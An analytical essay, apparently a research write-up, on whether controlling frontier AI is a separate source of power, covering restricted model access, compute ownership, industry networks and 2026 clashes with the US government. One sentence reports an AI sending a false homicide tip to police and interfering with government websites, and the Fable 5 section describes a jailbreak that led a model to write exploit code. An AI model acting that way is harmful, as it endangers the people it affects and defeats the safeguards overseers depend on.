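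The lag between closed and open-weight models limits how long control of a model can be a source of power. If Anthropic refuses to give a bank access to a model with a certain ability, and an open-weight model has the same ability six months later, the refusal gives Anthropic leverage over the bank for six months at most, unless it has something better to withhold by then. Unlike a landowner, who can keep land without improving it, an AI developer has to stay ahead to keep this kind of influence.

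### Who owns the computing power

Access to the means of training AI is much more unequal than access to its use. Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025 Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity, and that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned well over half. All five are American and were already large companies before the current AI boom.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 AI supercomputers built between 2019 and 2025. The United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the data and China about 15 per cent. Companies' share rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell. The data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, and secretive owners are probably under-represented. The exact shares are therefore uncertain, but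 missing machines could not easily explain such a large shift towards companies.

The hierarchy among countries looks much as it did before, with the two strongest states on top. The relation between companies and states has changed much more. In 2019 a public laboratory could still own one of the leading machines for AI research. The change has left university researchers without the means to do research on frontier AI, though they are still free to do it. According to Marciniak, they can study small models and cheaper methods but may be unable to reproduce or challenge what companies report about frontier models.

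If control of AI simply followed ownership of chips, Anthropic, which has rented most of its computing power, would rank far below Amazon. It does not, which counts against a simple version of the capital view, although chip owners earn a great deal from renting out their chips.

### Who got the restricted models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software that the company decided not to release it generally. Instead it started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to the model so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. The named partners besides Anthropic were Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain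 important software also got access, though most were not publicly identified at the time.

The 11 partners, all American, include some of the world's most valuable companies. Nvidia, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company were the top five, Broadcom was not far behind, and JPMorgan Chase was the most valuable bank. Samsung and the German software company SAP were not among the partners, though their products are used almost everywhere.

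Several partners also had financial ties to Anthropic. Amazon and Google were its largest corporate investors, Microsoft and Nvidia had promised in November 2025 to invest up to $15 billion between them, and Broadcom was helping supply its chips. On the capital view, we would expect a company to favor its investors and suppliers, and nearly half of the named partners were one or the other.

But much of this has an innocent explanation. Apple, Google and Microsoft make the operating systems and browsers that billions of people use, so a flaw in their software endangers more people than a flaw in almost anyone else's. These companies are rich because so many people use their products, so choosing companies by wealth or by importance to security would produce similar lists.

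We can separate the two explanations by comparing rich organizations that make little widely used software with poor ones whose software is widely used. Saudi Aramco and Walmart are among the richest companies in the world, but neither was a named partner. The Linux Foundation was a named partner, although it is a non-profit with a tiny fraction of their income. It supports Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers. Anthropic also offered participants up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups, so participants did not need to be able to pay. Anthropic seems to have chosen partners by their importance to security, at least at the margin.

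This is weak evidence, since Aramco may never have asked for access or may have been one of the unnamed organizations. Free use of a new product is also a common way to win customers. According to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, both Anthropic and OpenAI often admitted major business customers to their restricted programmes.

OpenAI's equivalent consortium, Daybreak, gives selected organizations access to OpenAI's cybersecurity model. OpenAI also runs a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, in which individual security workers can apply by proving their identity. In April 2026 it announced that it was expanding the programme to thousands of people and hundreds of teams. Because individuals can apply, an unknown researcher can get access while a large company is still waiting for legal approval. This makes the programme a better place than Glasswing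 to look for people who got access before more powerful people or organizations.

### Who had to wait

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published an evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos Preview within a week of the model's announcement. In May 2026, the European Commission said that OpenAI had offered access to its latest cybersecurity model, but that the Commission's talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage.

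The British government got access before the European Commission, which is one of the clearest cases of a smaller government body getting access before a larger one. The European Union's economy is about five times the size of Britain's, and the Commission can regulate AI companies that do business in Europe. If access simply followed economic size or legal authority, the Commission should have come first.

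The case has several possible explanations, though. The British institute had tested earlier Anthropic models and had experienced staff. Britain is also an unusually close intelligence partner of the United States, so its early access fits the amplifier view. And a company might hesitate to give its most dangerous model to a regulator that could later use the results against it. That motive would make Anthropic's choice look more like a use of power, but there is no public evidence that it was the reason.

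Nationality mattered more openly in June 2026, when the American government began to lift its block on Mythos 5. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported that more than 100 American institutions could use the model again. The wider restrictions ended several days later, so even a rich foreign bank would have had to wait. In this case, however, the government rather than Anthropic decided who got access.

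Chinese companies have had to wait longest. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and in September 2025 it stopped serving companies anywhere that were majority-owned by firms from China or other countries it does not serve. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the change would cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Alibaba and Tencent could not buy an exemption, although they are far richer than CrowdStrike or the Linux Foundation.

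This fits the separate-source view. The capital view also has difficulty explaining why Anthropic gave up that much revenue, unless it was mainly trying to stop future competitors from learning from Claude, which was one of its stated worries. The amplifier view can explain the rule more easily, because the American government was already keeping advanced chips from Chinese companies, so the rule was consistent with the policy of the strongest state. A refusal to serve someone the American government wanted to supply would better distinguish the views.

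### Why a reversal would tell us more

Control of AI could be an independent source of power even if access to it follows existing rank. Armed force is an independent source of power, and access to it has usually followed rank too. Until 1871, for example, most officers in the British army's infantry and cavalry bought their commissions.

Military power was more clearly independent when it upset the social order, as when foot soldiers defeated mounted nobles in the early fourteenth century. The equivalent for AI would be an organization that ranked low in wealth, force and legitimacy but got a powerful model, and gained influence over higher-ranked organizations because of that model.

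Documented cases show that wealth and size do not fully determine who gets access to AI. The Linux Foundation became a named partner in Glasswing ahead of much richer organizations, and Britain's institute tested Mythos before the European Commission could. The foundation benefited from its central place in the world's software, and the institute from its expertise and American connections. However, these cases do not show that access has changed anybody's rank.

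Cases of organizations rising by using other companies' models are harder to document. The best known is probably Anysphere, which four students from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded in 2022. Its programming tool, Cursor, originally relied on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. By November 2025, Anysphere's annualized revenue exceeded $1 billion, and investors valued the company at $29.3 billion. It could hardly have grown this much without access to frontier models.

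But thousands of other start-ups could buy the same models, so access alone cannot explain why Anysphere did better. Its gain was wealth, which is what we would expect a good product to bring under the capital view. It also depended on models that their holders could withdraw, as Windsurf's customers had learned a few months earlier, so its rise is better evidence of the value of using AI than of the power of controlling it.

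No participant in Glasswing or Daybreak has publicly documented a comparable rise as a result of its restricted access. This is not very surprising, because the programmes were only months old in December 2026 and Glasswing's best-known members had little room to rise. Nvidia, for example, was already the world's most valuable company. Researchers would do better to follow the small software projects and individual security workers who were given access, and see whether governments and large companies began to defer to them.

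A convincing study would need the names of rejected applicants as well as successful ones. Suppose a holder admits 50 of 100 applicants of similar size, in an order unrelated to their connections. If, a year later, those 50 have gained contracts, official appointments or influence over technical standards and the other 50 have not, access is a likely cause. If the richest applicants got in first, the same result would be very weak evidence that access was the cause. So far the holders have published lists of selected partners but not of the applicants they refused.

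The most useful records probably date from April to June 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI mostly chose participants themselves. In July, sources told CNBC that the White House would have to approve participants in future, although an official denied that the government gave approvals. Later lists of participants may therefore reflect the government's preferences as much as the companies', which would make it harder to tell whose power they show.

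## Whether AI holders form networks that cut across states, markets and churches

Whether AI holders form their own networks is the test that comes most directly from Mann's theory, in which each source of social power has its own organization and boundaries. If AI control is a separate source, AI holders should form lasting ties that do not simply follow the boundaries of states, markets or churches. The shape of the network behind somebody's influence is more informative than the influence itself. Rich companies, strong armies and popular parties can all sway a government, so influence over officials does not show which source of power was used.

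### The medieval Church as a standard

Around 1200 the Catholic Church had bishops and monasteries in dozens of kingdoms and principalities, many of them at war with each other. Its clergy wrote in Latin, followed the same canon law and could usually insist on trial in a church court rather than a royal one. A Cistercian abbot from Yorkshire attended the same assemblies in Burgundy as abbots from Spain and Hungary.

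The clergy also used these ties to get outsiders to act. In 1208 Pope Innocent III ordered the English clergy to stop holding most services, to make King John accept Stephen Langton as archbishop of Canterbury. Most obeyed for six years, even though John seized their property. John accepted Langton in 1213, partly because he feared a French invasion. The Church's network was therefore only part of why the pope won, but he would have had much less to threaten John with if the clergy had obeyed only their king.

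As Schroeder explains, Mann distinguishes this kind of ideological power, which reaches across existing boundaries, from what he calls immanent morale, which strengthens an existing organization. Fascist street paramilitaries are an example of immanent morale. Shared beliefs among AI companies could do either. They would resemble medieval Christendom if they joined American and Chinese developers in a common organization, but would be closer to morale if they only rallied American companies behind their own government.

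The Church is a demanding standard because it had more than a thousand years to build its institutions, while Anthropic has had five. We shouldn't expect AI holders to have their own courts already, but we can look for early versions of what the Church had, such as rules that members follow even against their own interests and a way to settle disputes without going to a government.

### Measuring whether ties cross a boundary

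In *Informal Networks and Organizational Crises*, David Krackhardt and Robert Stern (1988) introduced a simple measure called the E-I index:

E-I index = (E − I) ÷ (E + I)

E is the number of external ties, which join members of different groups, and I is the number of internal ties, which join members of the same group. The index runs from −1, when all ties are internal, to +1, when all are external. Krackhardt and Stern argued that organizations cope better with crises when friendships cross departmental lines, and six trials of an experiment supported this. They also thought that this pattern does not arise naturally and that somebody has to design it, which may be true of ties between countries as well.

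Suppose two countries each have an AI developer, a cloud provider and a chip maker. Within each country, the three companies all have contracts with one another, which makes six ties in total. Two more ties cross the border, one between the developers and one between the chip makers.

| Grouping (invented figures) | Internal ties | External ties | E-I index | Average if ties were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
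| By country | 6 | 2 | −0.5 | +0.2 |
| By line of business | 2 | 6 | +0.5 | +0.6 |

The last column is needed because zero is not a neutral score. Six companies form 15 possible pairs, and 9 of these pairs cross the border, so ties placed at random would usually cross it. Researchers rearrange the ties by computer thousands of times and compare the real index with the results. Here only about one random arrangement in 180 has as few as two cross-border ties, so the companies clearly prefer partners at home. The score of +0.5 by line of business is slightly below what chance would produce, so it is not a sign of boundary crossing.

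If control of advanced AI is a separate source of power, we would expect ties between organizations to show two patterns together. When researchers group organizations by whether they control AI, ties should stay within the group more often than chance predicts. When they group the same organizations by country, ties should cross borders more often than chance predicts. The medieval clergy would probably have shown both patterns.

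All three AI holders are American, so any ties among them give an index of −1 by country. Random rearrangement would also give −1. To test whether ties cross borders, researchers have to include developers in other countries, above all China. They also have to examine what each tie consists of, because the index counts a contract for computing power and a shared moral rule as one tie each.

### Investments and supply contracts

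AI companies have unusually tangled business relations, and Anthropic's with Google are one example. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, all of which use its chips. In October 2025 the chip maker AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for a cent each if OpenAI bought enough AMD chips and met other conditions.

These ties mix the roles of owner, supplier, customer and rival, but ordinary business ties can do the same. Apple and Samsung fought over patents for years while Apple was buying Samsung's components.

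The contracts would be stronger evidence if they carried common rules about AI. Most of the terms that companies have published concern money and capacity, although outsiders usually see only part of a contract. One exception is the October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, which made some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence. OpenAI defines this as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and a panel of independent experts would have to confirm that OpenAI had built it. This clause is specific to AI, but its purpose was to settle what each company could use and sell.

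The main corporate investors and suppliers that Anthropic has disclosed are all American, so its index by country is −1. This is weak evidence of Anthropic's preferences, because most of the companies able to supply so much computing power are American. Overall, the business ties largely fit what the capital view predicts, since they follow investment and supply.

### Staff who move between companies

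Researchers carry habits and convictions from one laboratory to another. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, estimated in 2025 that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, moved to Anthropic in May 2024 after complaining publicly that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety.

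These personal ties sometimes work against an employer's commercial interest. In March 2026 more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, signed a court brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, although a weaker Anthropic would have benefited both employers. The signatories were defending limits on how governments use AI, so the brief is one of the best examples of a rule shared across companies. However, they signed as individuals, and the brief did not bind the people who decide how OpenAI and Google use their models. It may therefore show a profession with shared norms, which Schroeder would not consider enough for a separate source of power.

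People also move between companies and governments. Sriram Krishnan was a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, then advised the White House on AI from January 2025 to June 2026. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly then approached him about running a new standards body, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, became an adviser to both Microsoft and Anthropic in 2025. Banks and arms makers hire former officials too, so these moves do not distinguish AI from other industries. Showing a general pattern would also require evidence about the careers of ordinary staff, not just a few well-known people.

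### Agreements with foreign governments

In May 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme that offers to help governments build data centres on their own territory and adapt ChatGPT to local needs. George Osborne, a former British finance minister, heads it. OpenAI said from the start it would coordinate the programme with the American government.

The largest early project was a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi. The emirate's G42 agreed to build it, and OpenAI and the American company Oracle agreed to operate it. President Trump had helped unveil the surrounding campus during a visit that month. In November 2025, during the Saudi crown prince's visit to Washington, xAI and the Saudi state-backed company Humain announced a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia.

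MGX, an investment fund backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, giving the three rivals a common shareholder. These ties cross borders, but they connect American companies with governments friendly to the United States, under American licences. This fits the amplifier view's prediction that ties follow states and their alliances.

Britain signed a memorandum with Anthropic in February 2025 and one with OpenAI that July, both about using AI in public services. Neither is legally binding, and Britain is an even closer American ally. An agreement that an AI holder kept despite American objections would be much stronger evidence.

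### Shared safety rules

AI companies made their widest set of common promises in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul organized by Britain and South Korea. Sixteen companies from six countries promised to set limits on the risks they would accept from their most advanced models, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks within those limits. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, the Emirati company G42 and the Chinese developer Zhipu.

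If we count a shared signature as a tie between every two companies, there are 120 ties, of which 82 cross a national border, giving an E-I index of +0.37. This score reflects only which companies signed. Every possible pair is already tied, so rearranging the ties at random changes nothing. Each company also sets its own limits and judges whether it has met them, whereas an abbot was bound by canon law that he could not write himself.

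The Frontier Model Forum is smaller but has more regular work. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded it in July 2023. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* describes an agreement, signed by all its members in March 2025, to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them and worrying new abilities. For example, a member that discovers a way past a model's safeguards can warn the others. The agreement is voluntary, and it involves competitors sharing information that could embarrass them. But American banks have exchanged warnings about cyberattacks since 1999, and few people regard this as a new source of power.

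In April 2026 the Forum's leading members, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reportedly began using it to share ways of detecting Chinese developers who train their own models on the output of American ones (*Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, relaying a Bloomberg story). If the companies can stop this copying together, they have some distributive power that none of them had alone. But they are also protecting their products from competitors, and the line between members and outsiders follows a national border.

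In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more ambitious plan, a standards body for frontier AI. In September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors.

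The proposed members are only the three AI holders, which makes this the closest thing yet to an organization based on AI control. Its first evaluations would probably not cover Meta and most developers of open-weight models, but its standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worry that it would shut competitors out. Shutting them out would be a clear sign of power over others, although cartels do the same for ordinary economic reasons.

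The three companies first wanted a body with federal oversight, but the plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three to agree on standards among themselves before it became more involved, as 李 recounts in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The project is growing in a gap that the government left open, as interstitial emergence would lead us to expect, but the government also pointed the companies towards it.

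Their model is FINRA, a private organization that regulates American brokers. FINRA can punish brokers because the law requires most of them to belong to it, and a federal agency supervises its work. No law would require developers to join the AI body, and the companies have not settled what it could do to a developer that broke its rules. It might still gain some power if insurers or large customers refused to deal with uncertified developers. The most informative case would be one in which it told one of its founders to delay a profitable model and the founder obeyed.

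### Self-government under a White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised to adopt internal controls, hire independent auditors and set up board committees to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". He also predicted that the companies would police each other (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). By October, VandeHei and Allen were describing the companies' arrangements as a national structure of self-government.

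On paper, however, the accord connects each company to the White House and creates very few obligations between the companies. Each company promised to supervise itself, with the help of an auditor it hires. If a later president abandoned the accord, hardly anything in it would connect the six companies. The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, could continue without any particular government, as the Church did when a king died.

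The government has also been tightening the arrangement. Anthropic disclosed in October that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the police in Philadelphia and had interfered with government websites. A White House task force responded that reporting such incidents and repairing any harm were "not optional" for companies.

In December the six companies agreed with the same task force to hire their auditors by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. LaCasse adds in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that it is not known what would happen to a company that missed a deadline. The companies therefore govern themselves with the government's permission,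 and the government has not yet shown that it can enforce the terms.

King Charles III brought many of the same companies together in Scotland in September. Their talks produced the Dumfries House Principles, ten statements about keeping AI safe and under human control, published on 4 December. LaCasse calls the companies signatories, while the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says only that their staff contributed. The foundation ran the talks, and its director said the gathering would have been impossible without the king. In Seoul, Washington and Scotland, a state or its monarch brought the AI companies together, so these occasions are weak evidence that the companies have a network of their own.

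### Plans to distribute wealth

Taxing the rich and paying benefits are normally tasks for a state. In October 2026, VandeHei and Allen described three plans for AI companies or their leaders to share out some of their wealth themselves.

Anthropic pledged 5 per cent of its shares to a new fund for public benefit. At a valuation of $2 trillion, somewhat higher than the one investors paid in November, these shares would be worth $100 billion, more than the Gates Foundation's endowment. Elon Musk promised every American child a share in SpaceX, which would cost about $10.5 billion, or less than $150 per child. Sam Altman suggested giving the American government 5 per cent of OpenAI through a national investment fund, which might pay dividends to citizens as Alaska's fund does from oil money. His plan would probably need Congress's approval.

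The sums are large for gifts but small compared with a state's budget. The American government spends about $7 trillion a year, so $100 billion would pay for roughly five days. The plans also lack the compulsion that makes taxation a form of political power, since Musk can give away his own shares but can't make Google contribute.

Andrew Carnegie paid for more than 2,500 libraries with a fortune from steel, and many towns had to promise money for upkeep before they got one. Rich donors can therefore shape public life without AI. The capital view explains these gifts well, as donors turning wealth into goodwill and influence. The three plans also show no common policy among AI holders, since one would give control of the money to a company's fund, another to individual families and the third to the government.

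### Dealings with churches

Technology companies' contacts with the Vatican predate the current AI boom. According to the US Conference of Catholic Bishops' article *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, executives from Google, LinkedIn and other Silicon Valley companies have met church leaders for nearly a decade in conversations called the Minerva Dialogues. In 2020 Microsoft and IBM joined the Pontifical Academy for Life in signing the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a short list of principles. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed it in 2023.

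In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching) about AI. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the launch. The National Catholic Reporter quoted a remark that the Vatican did not usually invite outsiders to such events. The pope still called AI an instrument of "domination, exclusion and death", a phrase Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia (2026) quoted in their headline, and demanded strict regulation.

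Some people hold positions at both AI companies and religious institutions. For example, Taylor Black is a Microsoft AI executive and also directs the AI institute at the Catholic University of America, according to the Mississippi Free Press' *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto*.

The record of ties between AI holders and churches is thin and consists mostly of meetings, speeches and statements of principle. The Vatican evidently thinks AI companies are important enough to address directly, but it also addresses bankers and arms makers. It would be stronger evidence if an AI holder changed a rule for its model at a church's request, or if Catholic schools and hospitals chose a model because of such a rule. Even less is publicly known about what other religious organizations have asked of AI holders or received from them.

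### Rivals at home and in China

AI companies compete for customers and also disagree about the rules they want. Google and OpenAI, for example, signed the July 2026 letter on open-weight models that Anthropic rejected. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reported that by August a separate group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, had more than 120 members and had proposed its own guidelines.

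Rivals can still belong to the same separate network. Between 1378 and 1417 two men, and later three, claimed to be pope, and kings took sides. But everyone involved agreed that there should be one Church, and a church council ended the split. AI companies have no comparable institution for settling disputes, and when Musk fell out with OpenAI, he sued it in an American court.

The border between the United States and China is a bigger obstacle. Both governments restrict or plan to restrict exports of AI technology, Anthropic refuses Chinese-owned customers, and the six companies that had joined the Frontier Model Forum by the end of 2024 were all American. Zhipu's signature in Seoul is a rare formal tie between Chinese and American developers, but foreign companies cannot enforce the commitments Zhipu made there.

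Informal ties across this border are stronger. The research group MacroPolo found that 38 per cent of the leading AI researchers working in the United States in 2022 had taken their first degrees in China. In March 2026 Anysphere, the American maker of Cursor, acknowledged that it had built a new model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from China's Moonshot AI. People on both sides therefore share methods and sometimes models. But a researcher who moves to California works under her new employer's rules, and a company that builds on published weights does not have to accept their maker's views on how people should use AI.

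## Who prevails when AI companies and governments conflict

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agree with the American government on many issues, but their disagreements are more informative, because an observer can't tell which side is getting its way when both want the same thing. For each disagreement, researchers should record what each side wanted beforehand, what each could threaten, how the dispute ended, and what the winner had to do or give up to win. Dahl's measure of power leaves out the last item, which matters because a government that gets its way with a single letter is in a stronger position than one that needs years of litigation and annoys its allies for the same result.

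### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and the less restricted Mythos 5 for selected partners in Project Glasswing. Three days later the US government forced the company to withdraw both.

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The times given here for 12 June come from a New York Times article, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026). At 1:15 p.m., officials telephoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take down its most advanced models. Anthropic asked what the danger was. At 5:21 p.m., it received a letter from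 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

Under Lutnick's terms, Anthropic needed a licence to offer either model abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own foreign employees. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it disobeyed. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow, that other public models could find the same flaws, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new frontier releases. It still wanted officials to be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

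Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use unprecedented. The department had written rules for exporting model weights but had never treated a model itself as a controlled technology. It had also said in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not needed a review by other departments.

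The government could therefore overrule a company worth nearly $1 trillion within an afternoon, without a new law or court order. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, while Anthropic negotiated.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a group of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access. Fable remained unavailable until 1 July, the day after the department lifted the controls on both models.

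By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocked more harmless programming requests than before, so some of the cost fell on users. Anthropic made four commitments to the government as well:

- It would give officials expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards and staff to help test them.
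- It would quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let them test its fixes.
- It would set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing.
- It would work towards a voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

Anthropic would probably have done some of what it committed to anyway. It had been letting the government test its models for nearly two years, and it described the commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. Only the new proposals count as the government's influence. The published terms gave officials no say in how Anthropic trains Claude and no general veto over its releases.

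The government may have gained more from the demonstration than from the concessions. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

### Competing accounts of the motive

The official reason was national security, and Kessler said the letter was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. But according to the New York Times, the Commerce Department had tested Fable earlier without finding significant concerns, and several officials thought a document from Amazon was misleading because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same worrying abilities. Anthropic later reported that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

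Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said that almost nobody in cybersecurity saw a factual basis for the action (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). This is substantial evidence against the government's stated reason, though officials may have had classified information they did not share.

David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, gave a different account. He wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak and that "Dario refused". A person briefed on Amodei's conversations replied that the company had been happy to discuss it. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. These accounts are compatible, since a company can discuss a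 flaw and still refuse to withdraw its product.

Amazon's role is harder to interpret. Several people told the New York Times that a message from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had influenced the White House more than any other warning. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns, but insisted that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". If the message did cause the suspension, Amazon gained influence through the state over Anthropic's products that its non-voting shares did not give it. But Amazon also sells Claude through its cloud business, so it could lose sales from the suspension.

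Others suspected that the government was punishing the company, which was already fighting the Pentagon. The day after the letter, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "every passing day" proved he had been right to expel it. This explanation fits the government's failure to restrict OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It fits less well with OpenAI's next model, because OpenAI had to limit that release too, despite being on much better terms with the administration.

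The officials' motive affects what we can learn from the case. They were reacting to AI if they feared what Fable could do, but if they wanted to punish Anthropic, they could have done much the same to a disliked company in another industry.

### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone in late June, but two White House offices asked it to start with a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. An unnamed source said that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

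OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for a month. It thought it might have to stagger the release but did not expect to need government approval for each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). About 20 companies got access on 26 June. OpenAI publicly objected to using this process long term, but called compliance the "strongest path to broader availability".

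The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, twelve days later. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that Anthropic's experience was an implicit threat to every other developer. This is plausible, but OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's suspension, so it might have accepted some delay without the threat.

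By mid-July, according to CNBC's sources, the White House had also taken over choosing who participates in Glasswing and Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) calls the programme Gold Eagle. *美媒：特朗普政府加强AI模型发布管控，科技巨头话语权遭削弱* (凤凰网科技, 2026) gives a fuller version of the official denial, in which the official maintained that testing and meetings were voluntary and that companies alone decided when and how widely to release a model.

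If CNBC's sources are right, the government won the argument and also took over some control of AI itself. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the administration finished its framework for frontier models in August but was still keeping it secret when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions* in October.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to accept the same contract terms as other AI companies, but Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The contract was worth up to $200 million, about 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, so the threat of cancelling it would have put little pressure on Anthropic.

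In February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, writing, "We don't need it, we don't want it." The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI quickly signed its own contract for classified work. Anthropic sued, and by June a court had temporarily blocked both the ban and the label, according to *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026).

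Neither side clearly won. Anthropic kept its rule, which is some evidence of autonomy, but the Pentagon found another supplier. A rich company can also defy an American agency without a frontier model, as Apple did in 2016 when it refused to write software that would unlock a dead gunman's iPhone for the FBI. The government dropped the case after an outside party helped it open the phone.

By June, White House and intelligence officials were pushing forward a classified contract that would let the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying, use Anthropic's technology to analyse intelligence and find software flaws. The New York Times reported that many officials considered the technology too important to give up over the Pentagon's quarrel with the company. The president had told every agency to abandon Anthropic, and OpenAI was available as an alternative, but these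 officials were still trying to buy from Anthropic. This is the clearest case of a government starting to change course to obtain a model.

This evidence is limited because Hegseth's department did not change its position, and the reported contract was in progress but not signed. Some officials may also have wanted to end an embarrassing dispute, whatever they thought of the model.

The case also shows that recording a single result for the whole government would be misleading, because a company can lose to one department while another needs its help. The NSA officials who wanted Anthropic's technology had no part in the decision to suspend it on 12 June.

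### The executive order

The companies did better with the executive order on AI and cybersecurity that Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before the suspension. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, had suggested a licensing system like the one for new medicines. Technology companies and other White House officials resisted, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington research institute. A draft in May included only voluntary sharing of models before release, but the White House still cancelled the signing ceremony a few hours beforehand, reportedly after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders.

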